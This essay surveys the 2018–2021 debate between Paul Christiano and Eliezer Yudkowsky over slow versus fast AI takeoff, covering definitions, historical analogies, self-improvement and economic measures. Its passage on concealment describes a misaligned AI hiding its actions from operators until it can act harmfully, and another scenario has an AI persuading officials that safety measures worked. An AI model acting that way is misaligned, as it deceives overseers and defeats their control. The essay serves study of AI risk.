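# How the 2018–2021 debate over slow and fast AI takeoff shaped the strategies of AI labs and MIRI

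## What takeoff speed means and who disagreed about it

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Between 2018 and 2021, a small group of AI safety researchers argued over what that period would look like. Paul Christiano expected a series of increasingly useful systems to transform the economy well before any of them outclassed humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected the weaker systems to matter much less, and then an abrupt jump in capability. Writers on AI safety have since traced two opposed strategies to this disagreement. The large AI labs release each system, find out what goes wrong and try to correct it in the next one. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned from technical research to asking governments to halt the development of more capable AI. It is uncertain whether the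 takeoff debate produced either strategy, partly because people meant several different things by "slow" and "fast".

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work a human can, and a superintelligence is one far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Neither term has a sharp boundary, so in a 2023 report published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them.

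Scenarios of a very short takeoff usually involve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain speeds up the next. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought that a badly aligned superintelligence could kill everyone. They cared about takeoff speed because it affected how much warning people would get, and how much practice on weaker systems, before a failure became irreversible.

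### The argument before 2018

Yudkowsky had debated a version of this question a decade earlier with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In late 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky argued that a single AI could improve itself so quickly that the rest of the world would lose any ability to control it, an outcome known as "foom". Hanson denied that one project would pull so far ahead of the others. But Barnett (2020) points out in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* that Hanson has also argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double on a timescale of months, so the two disagreed more about whether one project would dominate than about speed. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* reprints the posts with a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate.

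Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, replaced much of that vocabulary with his own in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined takeoff as the time from a roughly human-level system to one with "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". On his scale, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He treated the rate of improvement as the effort and skill going into the system ("optimization power") divided by the system's resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the chapter on takeoff, Bostrom thought that optimization power would probably rise during takeoff while recalcitrance fell, so a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. The guide does not accept this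 argument, which it calls one of the most controversial in the book.

### Three questions in one phrase

Christiano (2018) reopened the debate on 24 February with *Takeoff speeds*, in which he said he expected a slow takeoff. Readers soon complained about the word "slow". One said it suggested decades of human-level robots walking about while institutions adapted, whereas Christiano was describing a few years of extremely rapid change. That reader proposed "moderate", which is also the term Bostrom's scale would give. "Takeoff speed" covers at least three questions, and a person can answer "slow" to one and "fast" to another.

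Bostrom's scale measures takeoff in calendar time, which works only if everyone agrees when takeoff starts and ends. In a comment on Christiano's post, Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that neither of Bostrom's endpoints is the one that matters for strategy. He preferred to mark the points when an AI can match an average human engineer in at least one messy, real-world scientific area, and when it is strong enough to prevent anyone else from deploying a rival. He also found it unclear whether Bostrom's bar for superintelligence stays fixed at humanity's abilities in 2014 or rises as everyone else's tools improve. Steady acceleration makes takeoff even harder to date. If world output doubles in sixteen years, then eight, then four, then two, an observer who counts all four doublings would say takeoff lasted thirty years, while one who counts only the last would say two.

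Whether capability stays on its earlier trend is a separate question. Katja Grace, who led the forecasting project AI Impacts, measured a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same improvement. Barnett inverted her definition, calling a takeoff continuous if AI develops roughly as past progress would lead one to expect. Whether a takeoff fits that definition depends heavily on which period one extrapolates from. Barnett gave the example of someone projecting the nineteenth century's technological progress from the eighteenth's, who would have guessed far too low.

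Whether progress looks discontinuous also depends on what one plots. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, complained that people who attached the word "discontinuity" to his view had usually misread it. His argument did not depend on a single system's ability jumping during training. He pointed to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its learning curve had no massive jumps, but it was much steeper than that of the earlier AlphaGo, whose design DeepMind had taken apart and rebuilt. Grace replied that she had always meant the comparison between a new system and the one before it, so the two were closer, at least on the definition, than their vocabulary suggested.

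A continuous takeoff can still be short. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher or lower than the point a millimetre away. Davidson forecast a takeoff of this kind, with about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by value, and AI that can do all of them, and significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. In a hypothetical case, an AI able to transform the economy might take 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations to train, and a superintelligence 10³⁴. If developers multiply the computing power in their largest training runs by a little over three each year, the two systems arrive about a year apart with no break in the trend.

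Christiano's definition instead concerns the state of the world just before AGI. Takeoff is slow in his sense if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At around 3% a year, which is closer to the world economy's growth in recent decades, doubling takes some 23 years. "Complete" means that the four years end before the one-year doubling begins. Without that requirement the condition would be trivial, because in a growing economy, output also doubles over any four years that include a one-year doubling. Takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. Barnett adds a third possibility, "no takeoff", in which output never doubles in a single year.

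World output stood in for Christiano's broader claim that systems somewhat worse than AGI would be almost as consequential, and would therefore have transformed the world before AGI arrived. He wrote that the main disagreement was about what happens before superintelligence, not after it. Yudkowsky picked out that sentence for comment three years later, in a transcript the two published. Christiano imagined people carrying out their plans for AGI in a world where "everything is already going crazy". He thought his opponents imagined a world much like that of 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

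Bensinger located the disagreement in the same place from the other side. He wrote that MIRI and Christiano differed less over months against years than over whether the world would first see "proto-AGI that's nearly as good as AGI in all strategically relevant capabilities". (With Hanson, he thought, the dispute was different again, and had more to do with whether AGI would be a discrete software product invented at a particular time and place.)

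The two sides' predicted timelines support Bensinger's reading. Christiano, the advocate of slow takeoff, expected months rather than years between AI that is better than humans at everything and the "singularity", the point at which technological change runs away completely. Bensinger often summed up MIRI's position as AGI destroying or saving the world within five years of its development. Judged by duration alone, Christiano's view could have been called fast takeoff and MIRI's slow. Christiano did not think the interval before the singularity mattered much for strategy, because he expected that a failure of alignment would kill everyone before that interval began. The two sides disagreed about how useful and how disruptive the systems before AGI would be.

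### The people and the organisations

When he wrote the essay, Christiano was an alignment researcher at the AI lab OpenAI. In 2021 he left and founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. An index to Astral Codex Ten lists both roles in its entry *Paul Christiano*. He was less certain of his view than his place in the debate suggests. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the same blog, reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

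Yudkowsky was a research fellow at MIRI, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that he had helped found in 2000 under another name. Soares ran it. For most of this period, its staff worked on the mathematics of alignment. They were the best-known believers in fast takeoff, but they published no full reply to Christiano for three years. When a reader asked in 2019 whether any rebuttal existed, Bensinger answered that MIRI had not found time to write one and that nobody should take its silence as agreement.

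Yudkowsky replied in September 2021, after Richard Ngo asked him to respond to the essay. Ngo worked at OpenAI and had earlier been at DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. He was one of several outsiders who debated Yudkowsky and Soares in chatroom conversations that autumn. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, took part in November. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting at Open Philanthropy, joined Christiano's side. Bensinger edited the logs and posted them as *2021 MIRI Conversations*. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic, the other laboratory whose strategy matters here, earlier that year.

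MIRI, itself a party to the dispute, summarizes the two main positions in its index to the conversations. In Christiano's view, people already have what is essentially AGI technology in systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and steady scaling over the coming decades will increase its impact gradually and predictably. In Yudkowsky's view, nobody yet knows how to build AGI or how far off it is, and once someone works it out, the result will probably come as a surprise and very quickly become able to save or destroy the world.

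### The main texts

*AI Takeoff*, an index on the forum LessWrong, supplies most of these dates. The conversations of 2021 appeared some weeks after they took place.

- 24 February 2018: Christiano, *Takeoff speeds*
- 26 February 2018: Katja Grace, *Will AI See Sudden Progress?*
- 1 March 2018: Rob Bensinger, *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*
- 23 August 2019: Daniel Kokotajlo, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*
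- 14 February 2020: Barnett, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*
- 14 April 2020: Katja Grace, *Discontinuous progress in history*
- 23 November 2020: Richard Ngo, *Continuing the takeoffs debate*
- 29 December 2020: Daniel Kokotajlo, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*
- 18 November 2021: *Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains*
- 22 November 2021: Yudkowsky and Christiano, *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"*
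- 25 November 2021: *Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress*
- 9 December 2021: *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*
- 4 April 2022: *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*
- 13 April 2022: Buck Shlegeris, *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI x-risk*

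## The arguments for a gradual and for a sudden takeoff

In his 2018 essay, Christiano gave one main argument for a gradual takeoff. He spent most of the rest explaining why none of the reasons other people had given for expecting a jump persuaded him. Yudkowsky replied in a chat channel on 14 September 2021, commenting on each section as he read it. Christiano joined him that evening, and they continued past midnight. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published the log in November. The exchange is bad-tempered in places, and they often use the same word for different things, but readers can usually work out which step of an argument Yudkowsky rejected.

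Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the tone of their debate suggests. Christiano expected people to see AGI coming and invest heavily in it. Yudkowsky also thought the first AGI would come from a project that was trying to build one, and he accepted that it would have forerunners. But he objected to Christiano's summary of the dispute, which was that under a slow takeoff AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. The summary is true if "sooner" is measured relative to the arrival of superintelligence. In 2021, however, people who believed in a slow takeoff usually expected the large effects at a later date than Yudkowsky did, because they thought superintelligence was further off.

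### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano started from the observation that if many people are trying to do something, and a slightly worse version is easier and almost as good, somebody will produce the slightly worse version first. He concluded that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have one that is a little less intelligent, and that this weaker system will already transform the world, bringing nearly as much economic growth and military power as the better one would. If both conclusions hold at every level of ability, AI's impact will grow without a sudden jump, because a slightly weaker system will have produced most of each new system's effects shortly before.

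He also made the argument in terms of money. If a company can raise enough to train an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train a system that could "merely radically transform the world", and collect six months of enormous profits. The same reasoning applies to military power. If AGI would confer a decisive strategic advantage, a rival could have spent less, earlier, on a smaller but still large advantage and used it to take the company's assets.

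Yudkowsky agreed that AGI would have forerunners but denied that they must have much effect. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical at the University of Chicago, it was almost critical and produced next to no power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but not ones that flew 80% slower. However abruptly AGI arrived, he said, someone would be able to look back and find systems that had foreshadowed it.

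Yudkowsky saw two conversions between a technology and its impact, from design to cognitive ability and from ability to effects on the world, and he thought either could be uneven. A program with nineteen of the twenty insights behind a later AI might not have 95% of its intelligence. AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI techniques, yet it broke the trend in computer Go. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's second program for predicting protein shapes, was good enough to start replacing other methods, unlike the first AlphaFold. Yudkowsky asked where he could find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and now has 10% of Amazon's market value, or the currency that used all but one of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions.

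When Christiano joined the chat, he said he had no strong view on whether an earlier system would contain 90% of the technology; his claim was about what that system could do. He argued that if some AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have reached superintelligence first.

This answers the Bitcoin and Amazon examples, which concern how many ideas two projects share, but it doesn't answer a narrower form of Yudkowsky's objection. Performance improves in small steps in some fields and not in others, and Christiano's argument requires AI to improve in small steps all the way to AGI. He expected that it would because many people would by then be spending a lot of money on it. The disagreement is therefore about whether technologies improve in small steps when people invest heavily in them, and whether the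 decisive step in AI will happen where the investment is.

### The record of earlier technologies

Yudkowsky thought Christiano had assumed the answer to that. In his reading, Christiano treated smooth progress as the default, showed that each argument for a jump might fail, and then returned to the default. Yudkowsky imagined a mirror-image essay that assumed a sudden takeoff and picked holes in the arguments for a gradual one. He had a point about the structure. Christiano closed by saying that each argument for fast takeoff was consistent with continuous, accelerating growth, so even together they did nothing to undermine it, but this is persuasive only to someone who already has a reason to expect such growth.

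In 2018 Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts collected the arguments for a sudden jump in progress around AGI and found none that raised its probability much above the low rate for technologies in general. By 2020 they had also examined several dozen technological trends to find out how often jumps occur, measuring each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it represented. They found ten events that each put some measure more than a century ahead of its previous trend. For example, the first nuclear weapons did this for explosive power per unit of weight, and the first transatlantic telegraph did it for the time needed to send a message across the ocean. Because the researchers had gone looking for jumps, ten in a few dozen is not an estimate of how often a randomly chosen technology makes one. Some of the ten also involved measures of little practical importance,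 such as the size of the largest ship. Their work suggests that jumps of more than a century are rare but possible, which supports a weaker presumption of gradual progress than the one Yudkowsky accused Christiano of making.

Computer Go was the AI example that the two sides examined most closely. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to it on 20 and 21 September. Christiano estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. (A stone is a unit of handicap. DeepMind treated it as worth 230 points on the Elo scale, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.) He first put AlphaZero five or six years ahead of schedule, but the gap grew when he redid the calculation in Elo points. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaZero was rated some 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, so it had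 made sixteen years' progress in about five. After allowing for extra hardware and for the way self-play exaggerates rating differences, he settled on about ten years and agreed that this was a lot more than five.

Christiano did not think AlphaGo counted against his view. Hardly anyone had spent money on Go before DeepMind, and the best programs were largely the work of individual programmers. He expected a burst of progress when a large laboratory takes over from individuals. He also expected such bursts to become rarer as a field grows, because the leading teams will already have made the easy gains. Yudkowsky worried that someone searching the past for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable would eventually find one. Christiano answered that the trend graph he was using dated from 2014, two years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

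Christiano eventually described the disagreement as "innovation" versus "industry". He argued that innovations start small and have usually turned into industries, with many competitors and steady improvement, by the time they matter to the world. He expected AI to follow computers, cars, solar panels and genome sequencing, and he thought Yudkowsky expected it to follow nuclear weapons. Even the bomb fitted the industrial pattern better than people supposed. The United States accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions, and only a couple of per cent of American munitions spending went to the Manhattan Project. The project cost tens of billions of dollars, and Christiano reckoned that a few more years and a few tens of billions more would have improved destruction per dollar significantly but not absurdly. He regarded the bomb as the outer limit of what was plausible for AI.

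Yudkowsky said one could as easily point to the Wright Flyer as to the bomb. He had already explained, on 15 September, why heavy investment did not reassure him. Christiano's argument requires that nobody can spend a billion dollars on the path that really leads to AGI before somebody else has spent a hundred million on it. This means there must be no secrets in the investor Peter Thiel's sense, things that a person could find out but few people know. Yudkowsky thought important inventions usually came from slightly to one side of where the money was going. The Wright brothers were a tiny part of all spending on travelling machines, and the first atomic pile was a tiny part of military research. He thought a small team on the edge of the field could likewise build the decisive prototype, even if a trillion dollars went into AI.

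Yudkowsky also doubted that investors act as early as Christiano's argument requires. When the two talked on 20 September, share prices were falling on news about Evergrande, a Chinese property company whose troubles Yudkowsky had been reading about for several weeks. He asked why investment in AI should arrive early enough to smooth out its effects if markets with so many participants could react late. Christiano pointed out that the market had fallen 1.5% after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks, and left readers to draw their own conclusions. Yudkowsky conceded that 2% was close to noise and said he had meant the wider swings.

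The historical evidence favours Christiano on how heavily funded technologies usually improve. It is much less informative about whether the last step to AGI will come from the heavily funded part of AI research, which was the part of the argument Yudkowsky attacked. Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Growth that sudden would mean many paths were still unexplored when the money arrived.

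### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano considered human evolution the best argument against his view. Chimpanzee brains are about a third the size of human brains and appear to work in much the same way, yet chimpanzees have almost no technology and humans have been to the Moon. If AI is similar, tripling a system's computing power and slightly adjusting its design might take it from nearly useless to able to change the world.

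Christiano replied that natural selection optimises for survival and reproduction, and improves steadily on those. Technological ability was a side effect, and properties that nobody is optimising often change abruptly. AI developers will optimise for usefulness from the start, so he expected a machine at the "chimpanzee" stage to be much more useful than a chimpanzee. He thought it would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018.

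He added that the prior probability of this explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the chimpanzee case. Suppose someone believes, before considering that case, that even if intelligence improves smoothly under deliberate effort, there is a 50% chance that evolution would neglect technology and then stumble on it. The jump from chimpanzees to humans then has a probability of at least 50% if intelligence is smooth, and at most 100% if it comes in lumps, so observing the jump can at most double the odds in favour of lumps. With a prior of 10%, it could multiply those odds by at most ten.

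Yudkowsky had little respect for a prior given to a story meant to explain away the few inconvenient facts available. He also argued from human evolution that, for some possible mind designs, a small modification can bring competence across an enormous range of subjects. Fairly few genes separate humans from chimpanzees, and they spread because they helped people chip flint handaxes, carry water and outwit each other. The resulting brains could also handle nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy, with some help from culture but no further change in the hardware. Natural selection was not selecting for this range of abilities, but that does not make the modification any larger.

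The two men largely agreed about the effect of deliberate optimisation. Yudkowsky accepted that AI built by people aiming for generality should progress along a somewhat different curve from the one evolution followed. GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play many different games, were already more general than an animal at a comparable stage, though also shallower. But he did not think it followed that some AI would reach 95% of human depth, cover 80% of the domains and have 10% of the impact. He thought that was one particular path through the possible designs, and that the difference between evolution and engineering did not guarantee AI would take it.

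If a small change can make an AI much more general, engineers may find it early, while their systems are still weak, or late. In the discussion thread *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, one commenter says such changes obviously exist, since humans evolved, and asks instead whether people building AI would overlook them. Christiano expected them to be found early. He argued that a "universal" AI, one that can keep learning and improving without limit, would be so useful that designers would accept a slower and more expensive system to get it. The first universal systems would therefore be slow and weaker than humans.

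Yudkowsky called that "very plausibly true" but denied that it made takeoff gradual. The developers of a weak universal system could give it a hundred times more computing power. It might also start with abilities no early human had, since it could draw on everything that machine learning extracts from large datasets. For Christiano's four-year doubling to happen, someone must first build an AI general enough to double the world economy but not general enough to improve itself without limit when scaled up. The economy must adopt it, and then nobody may build anything deeper for four years. Yudkowsky saw no reason to treat such a specific sequence as the default.

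Christiano found another version of the chimpanzee argument harder to answer. A reader of his essay pointed out that people of average IQ have brains about the same size as John von Neumann's but are much worse at making technology. His defence has less force here, because evolution has selected for something closer to technological ability among humans than it did among apes. Christiano tried an analogy with running. The standard deviation of finishing times in one half-marathon was a little over 10%, so a runner as exceptional as von Neumann, about four standard deviations out, would be some 50% faster than average. He then found that each 50% increase in the land speed record had taken about eight years, much less time than he had expected. If information technology improves ten times as fast as vehicles, going from an average mind to von Neumann's might take less than a year. He admitted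 that the comparison seemed to undermine his own point, and that he no longer thought it a very good one.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Ngo examined and criticised Christiano's reply about the chimpanzees. He moved only a little towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he considered the arguments on both sides speculative and thought they covered a small part of what should influence anyone's view. His caution seems about right, because the chimpanzee comparison is good evidence that small changes in design can produce large gains in generality, but poor evidence about when engineers who test every system for generality will come across such a change.

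### Self-improvement

Christiano applied his general rule to recursive self-improvement, arguing that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered by comparing self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where the chain reaction grows exponentially once each fission causes, on average, more than one further fission.

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. A pile that starts with *N* fissions has *N* × *kⁿ* after *n* generations. After 10,000 generations, the number of fissions falls to about 0.00005 of the starting number if *k* is 0.999, but grows to about 22,000 times the starting number if *k* is 1.001. A 0.2% change in *k* therefore changes the result by a factor of nearly 500 million.

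Self-improvement might have a threshold of the same kind. If each improvement an AI makes enables, on average, slightly less than one further improvement of equal size, progress dies away unless people keep adding to it. If it enables slightly more than one, progress sustains itself. Two almost identical AIs could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold, one mediocre at self-improvement and the other great in its results. Yudkowsky objected that by "before" Christiano seemed to mean five years before, when nothing in the argument ruled out five days. By his estimate, people took perhaps 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to being barely able to build AI. That is very short by evolution's standards, and he thought the corresponding gap for AI might be a month, or an hour.

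The pile does prove that a smooth change in design can have an abrupt effect, but its activity also rises below the threshold. If a pile just short of critical receives a steady supply of neutrons from outside, its activity settles at 1/(1 − *k*) times what the supply alone would produce, which is ten times at *k* = 0.9, a hundred times at 0.99 and a thousand times at 0.999. In AI research, human scientists correspond to the outside supply. Tools that could not keep progress going by themselves would still multiply what the scientists achieved, and the multiple would grow as the tools approached the threshold. People would have warning for as long as *k* took to rise from 0.9 towards 1, but we cannot work out from the physics how long that would be in AI.

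Christiano said that at some point AI will make the whole field of AI research move twice as fast. It might then take six months for the speed to double again, three months for the next doubling, and so on.

| Months after AI first doubles the speed of research | Speed of research compared with no help from AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times |
| 6 | 4 times |
| 9 | 8 times |
| 10.5 | 16 times |
| 11.25 | 32 times |

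The intervals are 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on, and their total never exceeds twelve months. Taken literally, this means research becomes infinitely fast after twelve months. Some physical limit would prevent that, but Christiano's "gradual" takeoff clearly includes an explosion. It differs from Yudkowsky's in what comes before the explosion. Extending the series backwards gives a year for the first doubling, and Christiano did speak elsewhere of doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months. During that first year, AI would already be speeding up research across the field, where anyone watching could see it.

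Christiano argued that the process would pass through this slow stage because AI overtakes human researchers when it contributes about as much as they do. Progress is then still running at roughly the human pace, and AI needs about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as useful. To skip the stage, AI would have to go suddenly from being far behind humans to doubling its ability every ten seconds. He compared expecting this to predicting that cultural evolution would be infinitely fast when it overtook biological evolution, when the obvious guess is that the two would be equally fast at that point.

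Yudkowsky did not accept that one could compare the speeds. He asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. He had a rough feeling that AI had progressed faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but could not say what he would put on the vertical axis of a graph. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how quickly the output from a fixed budget improves. Yudkowsky said this would be nice to know, but doubted that it bore on anything important.

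Yudkowsky and Christiano came closer to agreeing about bottlenecks. Yudkowsky asked whether research would count as twice as fast if AI sped up everything except the journal editors. Christiano said he meant the output of the whole system, including any delays. If human gatekeepers always held it back, AI would never double the field's speed, and he would have been wrong. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. His argument therefore depends on developers using each generation of AI to help build the next as soon as it is useful, because abilities that build up unused can take effect all at once.

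### Regulation, adoption and concealment

Even if AI improves smoothly, its effects on the economy may come suddenly. Yudkowsky thought law and habit would hold back most of what AI could do for the economy until an AI no longer needed anyone's permission. By 2021 scientists could design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the delay before patients received it was bureaucratic, so designing one in an hour would save almost no time. Perfect machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place, because most of them have nothing to do with language. He said a company on the verge of ending the world might have the technology for a true self-driving car but still be a few years away from regulatory approval.

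Christiano agreed that weak AI takes a long time to deploy and expected powerful AI to take very little time. By his usual reasoning, there would be systems in between that took an intermediate time. He also doubted that regulators everywhere would block everything. He saw room for improvement in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines, and thought some countries would surely be willing to build them. He added that AI could matter without reaching everyone. Google was already about 1% of the American economy, and he could imagine it and its peers growing to 10 or 20%.

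In the follow-up, Christiano and colleagues discussed a related threshold, the point at which a technology is complete enough to use. Yudkowsky compared GPT-3 to a self-driving car that can handle 99% of road situations but is almost worthless economically. He argued that such cars would be worth a great deal in a new city that fenced off its roads and allowed no other cars, but that building new cities is illegal or nearly so. He found it plausible that on an Earth with open borders and no limits on housing or medicine, output would double before AGI arrived, though perhaps not in four years. Christiano thought GPT-3's main problem was that it was "still really dumb". If so, its usefulness was limited by its ability, which improves gradually.

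Yudkowsky's other threshold concerns an AI's incentives. A badly aligned system that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would do nothing suspicious if it understood its position, because they would catch it. A slightly better system that was very sure it could hide everything could act harmfully. A rise of a few percentage points in ability would then change behaviour from causing none of the harm to causing all of it. This is a direct counterexample to the idea that a slightly worse AI has nearly the same effect, and more investment doesn't remove it. However, it assumes the weaker system is already misaligned, strategically competent and patient, and these assumptions are outside the scope of Christiano's economic argument.

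If the point about regulation is correct, Yudkowsky could not take a lack of economic upheaval before AGI as evidence of a jump in ability, because the economy would reveal little about how capable AI had become. Christiano called this his main update from the conversation. He had expected Yudkowsky to predict that an unknown company would suddenly make a fortune with AI. Yudkowsky instead thought that bureaucracy would prevent the fortune, but that such a company might still build an AI that ended the world.

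### Whether world output is the right test

These barriers matter for Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, compared with 100% for doubling in one. Takeoff is therefore slow by this definition if the world spends several years growing at several times its recent rate before growth becomes explosive.

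Christiano expected the growth rate to rise as output rose. In the simplest such model, known as hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is proportional to output, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before: eight years, then four, then two, then one. This pattern passes the test. Even a much sharper acceleration would pass if each doubling took at least a quarter as long as the one before, because a four-year doubling could then lead straight into a one-year doubling. The test would fail only if growth accelerated so abruptly that output doubled in one year without first completing a four-year doubling.

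Christiano pictured his opponents as expecting growth to go from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky replied that in his main scenario, growth instead stays at about 5% until everyone dies within seconds and the AI converts the planet to its own purposes. He argued that economic output is smooth because it adds up so many products with so many bottlenecks that no single improvement changes it much. He expected output to stay on trend until something bypassed the economy. He was willing to argue that no four-year doubling of output would come before the first one-year doubling, if consuming the solar system over a few days counted as that one-year doubling.

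Other critics objected to output as a measure of takeoff for reasons unrelated to sudden death. One reader of Christiano's definition imagined AI making half of everything people buy far cheaper. If that half becomes ten times cheaper, total costs fall to 55% of what they were, and if it becomes 10,000 times cheaper, they fall to about 50%. Measured output rises by a factor of about 1.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, although the affected goods are a thousand times cheaper in the second. Economic history gives another reason for caution about using output, since steam engines, dynamos and computers all required costly reorganisation before they raised productivity, and growth can slow while firms adapt.

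Daniel Kokotajlo made the most thorough case against measuring takeoff by economic growth, in December 2020. He wrote that people trying to reduce the danger from AI care about the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to affect the outcome. More capable AI would cause both that moment and faster growth, but each might require different abilities and follow them after a different delay. He thought the point of no return could well come years before any acceleration in growth, though he did not rule out the opposite order.

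He gave several ways this could happen. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political faction, whereas AI that replaces workers throughout the economy has to be cheaper than the workers. Raising economic output requires designing and testing products and building factories, which a coup doesn't require. Rival governments might keep their best systems off the market. A badly aligned AI might not even need to seize power if it could persuade officials that existing safety measures had worked and that the people calling for more were paranoid, as many respected humans would already be arguing.

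Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. But world output, on the long-run estimates he used, was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth took off around 1850. A commenter replied that the conquering countries had not been on the old trend. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, already fast by earlier standards, and by about 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought and agreed that the leading countries' output was a better measure than world output.

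He proposed to define a slow takeoff by the conditions people wanted from one: smaller failures before the catastrophic ones, a variety of AI systems, widespread alarm, capability spread over many projects, and a world that was already visibly strange. Those conditions could hold without a four-year doubling if new products took several years to deploy and people lost control in the meantime. They could also be absent when the doubling occurred. In one of his scenarios, a government builds an AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AGI neutralises its opponents early on, but it is too expensive to transform the economy for years, so the four-year doubling of output comes after the harm is done.

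Christiano discussed the post with Kokotajlo and was not convinced. He expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so that each generation could speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. This is an empirical claim about deployment, and the argument about forerunners does not establish it. Kokotajlo's objection does not refute Christiano's forecast of a four-year doubling, but it weakens the reason for caring about it. Estimating how much warning there will be requires looking directly at failures, public alarm and the spread of capability.

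### What they left unsettled

Yudkowsky and Christiano had great difficulty turning these arguments into predictions for the next few years. They discussed several bets, but both expected existing trends to continue for a while, and the event Yudkowsky was most confident about would leave no one alive to collect on a bet. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a reader's guide to the later discussions, the participants tended to talk past one another and struggled to find where they really differed or how to test those differences.

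At the end of the September discussion, Christiano identified what he thought was the real disagreement. Yudkowsky believed that some AI would be the first to scale with computing power, or to reach "the real core of generality", or to pass the equivalent of a multiplication factor of one. Christiano thought all of those models were "bonkers". Neither could name an earlier observation that someone who believed the models should expect and someone who rejected them should not. Christiano would accept that their disagreement had no observable consequences before the end, but in that case he did not want Yudkowsky to claim past events, such as AlphaGo, as successes for his view. Caring about output still felt alien to Yudkowsky, so he suspected that by talking about it they were missing some important difference between them.

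The next day, Yudkowsky did not rule out that the path to AGI would run through a crowded and well-funded industry, as Christiano supposed. He thought abrupt and fatal behaviour would appear even there, and said he might explain why when they resumed.

A week later, Christiano and Yudkowsky still did not agree on what each was claiming. Christiano said he could not tell whether Yudkowsky believed that big jumps happen constantly in comparable technologies, with slow adoption hiding their effects, or that AGI would be unusually prone to jumps. Yudkowsky had already said that he expected AGI to be different, and that if it were just like coal, nuclear weapons or viral biology, he would not be far more worried about it than about them. Christiano agreed with that much, but wished it led to a prediction about AI that someone could check in time.

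## How a view of takeoff is supposed to lead to a strategy

In his 2018 essay, Christiano listed what people would gain from a slow takeoff. AI's power to transform the world would become obvious well before AI killed anyone, researchers would have some time to try different approaches to safety, and policymakers would have time to understand and respond. But he added that all this would take only a few years, and that the world would be changing so quickly that people could easily fail unless they had prepared. This caveat was easy to overlook, and one reader admitted to having usually associated slow takeoff with a vague sense that ordinary institutions would handle the problem.

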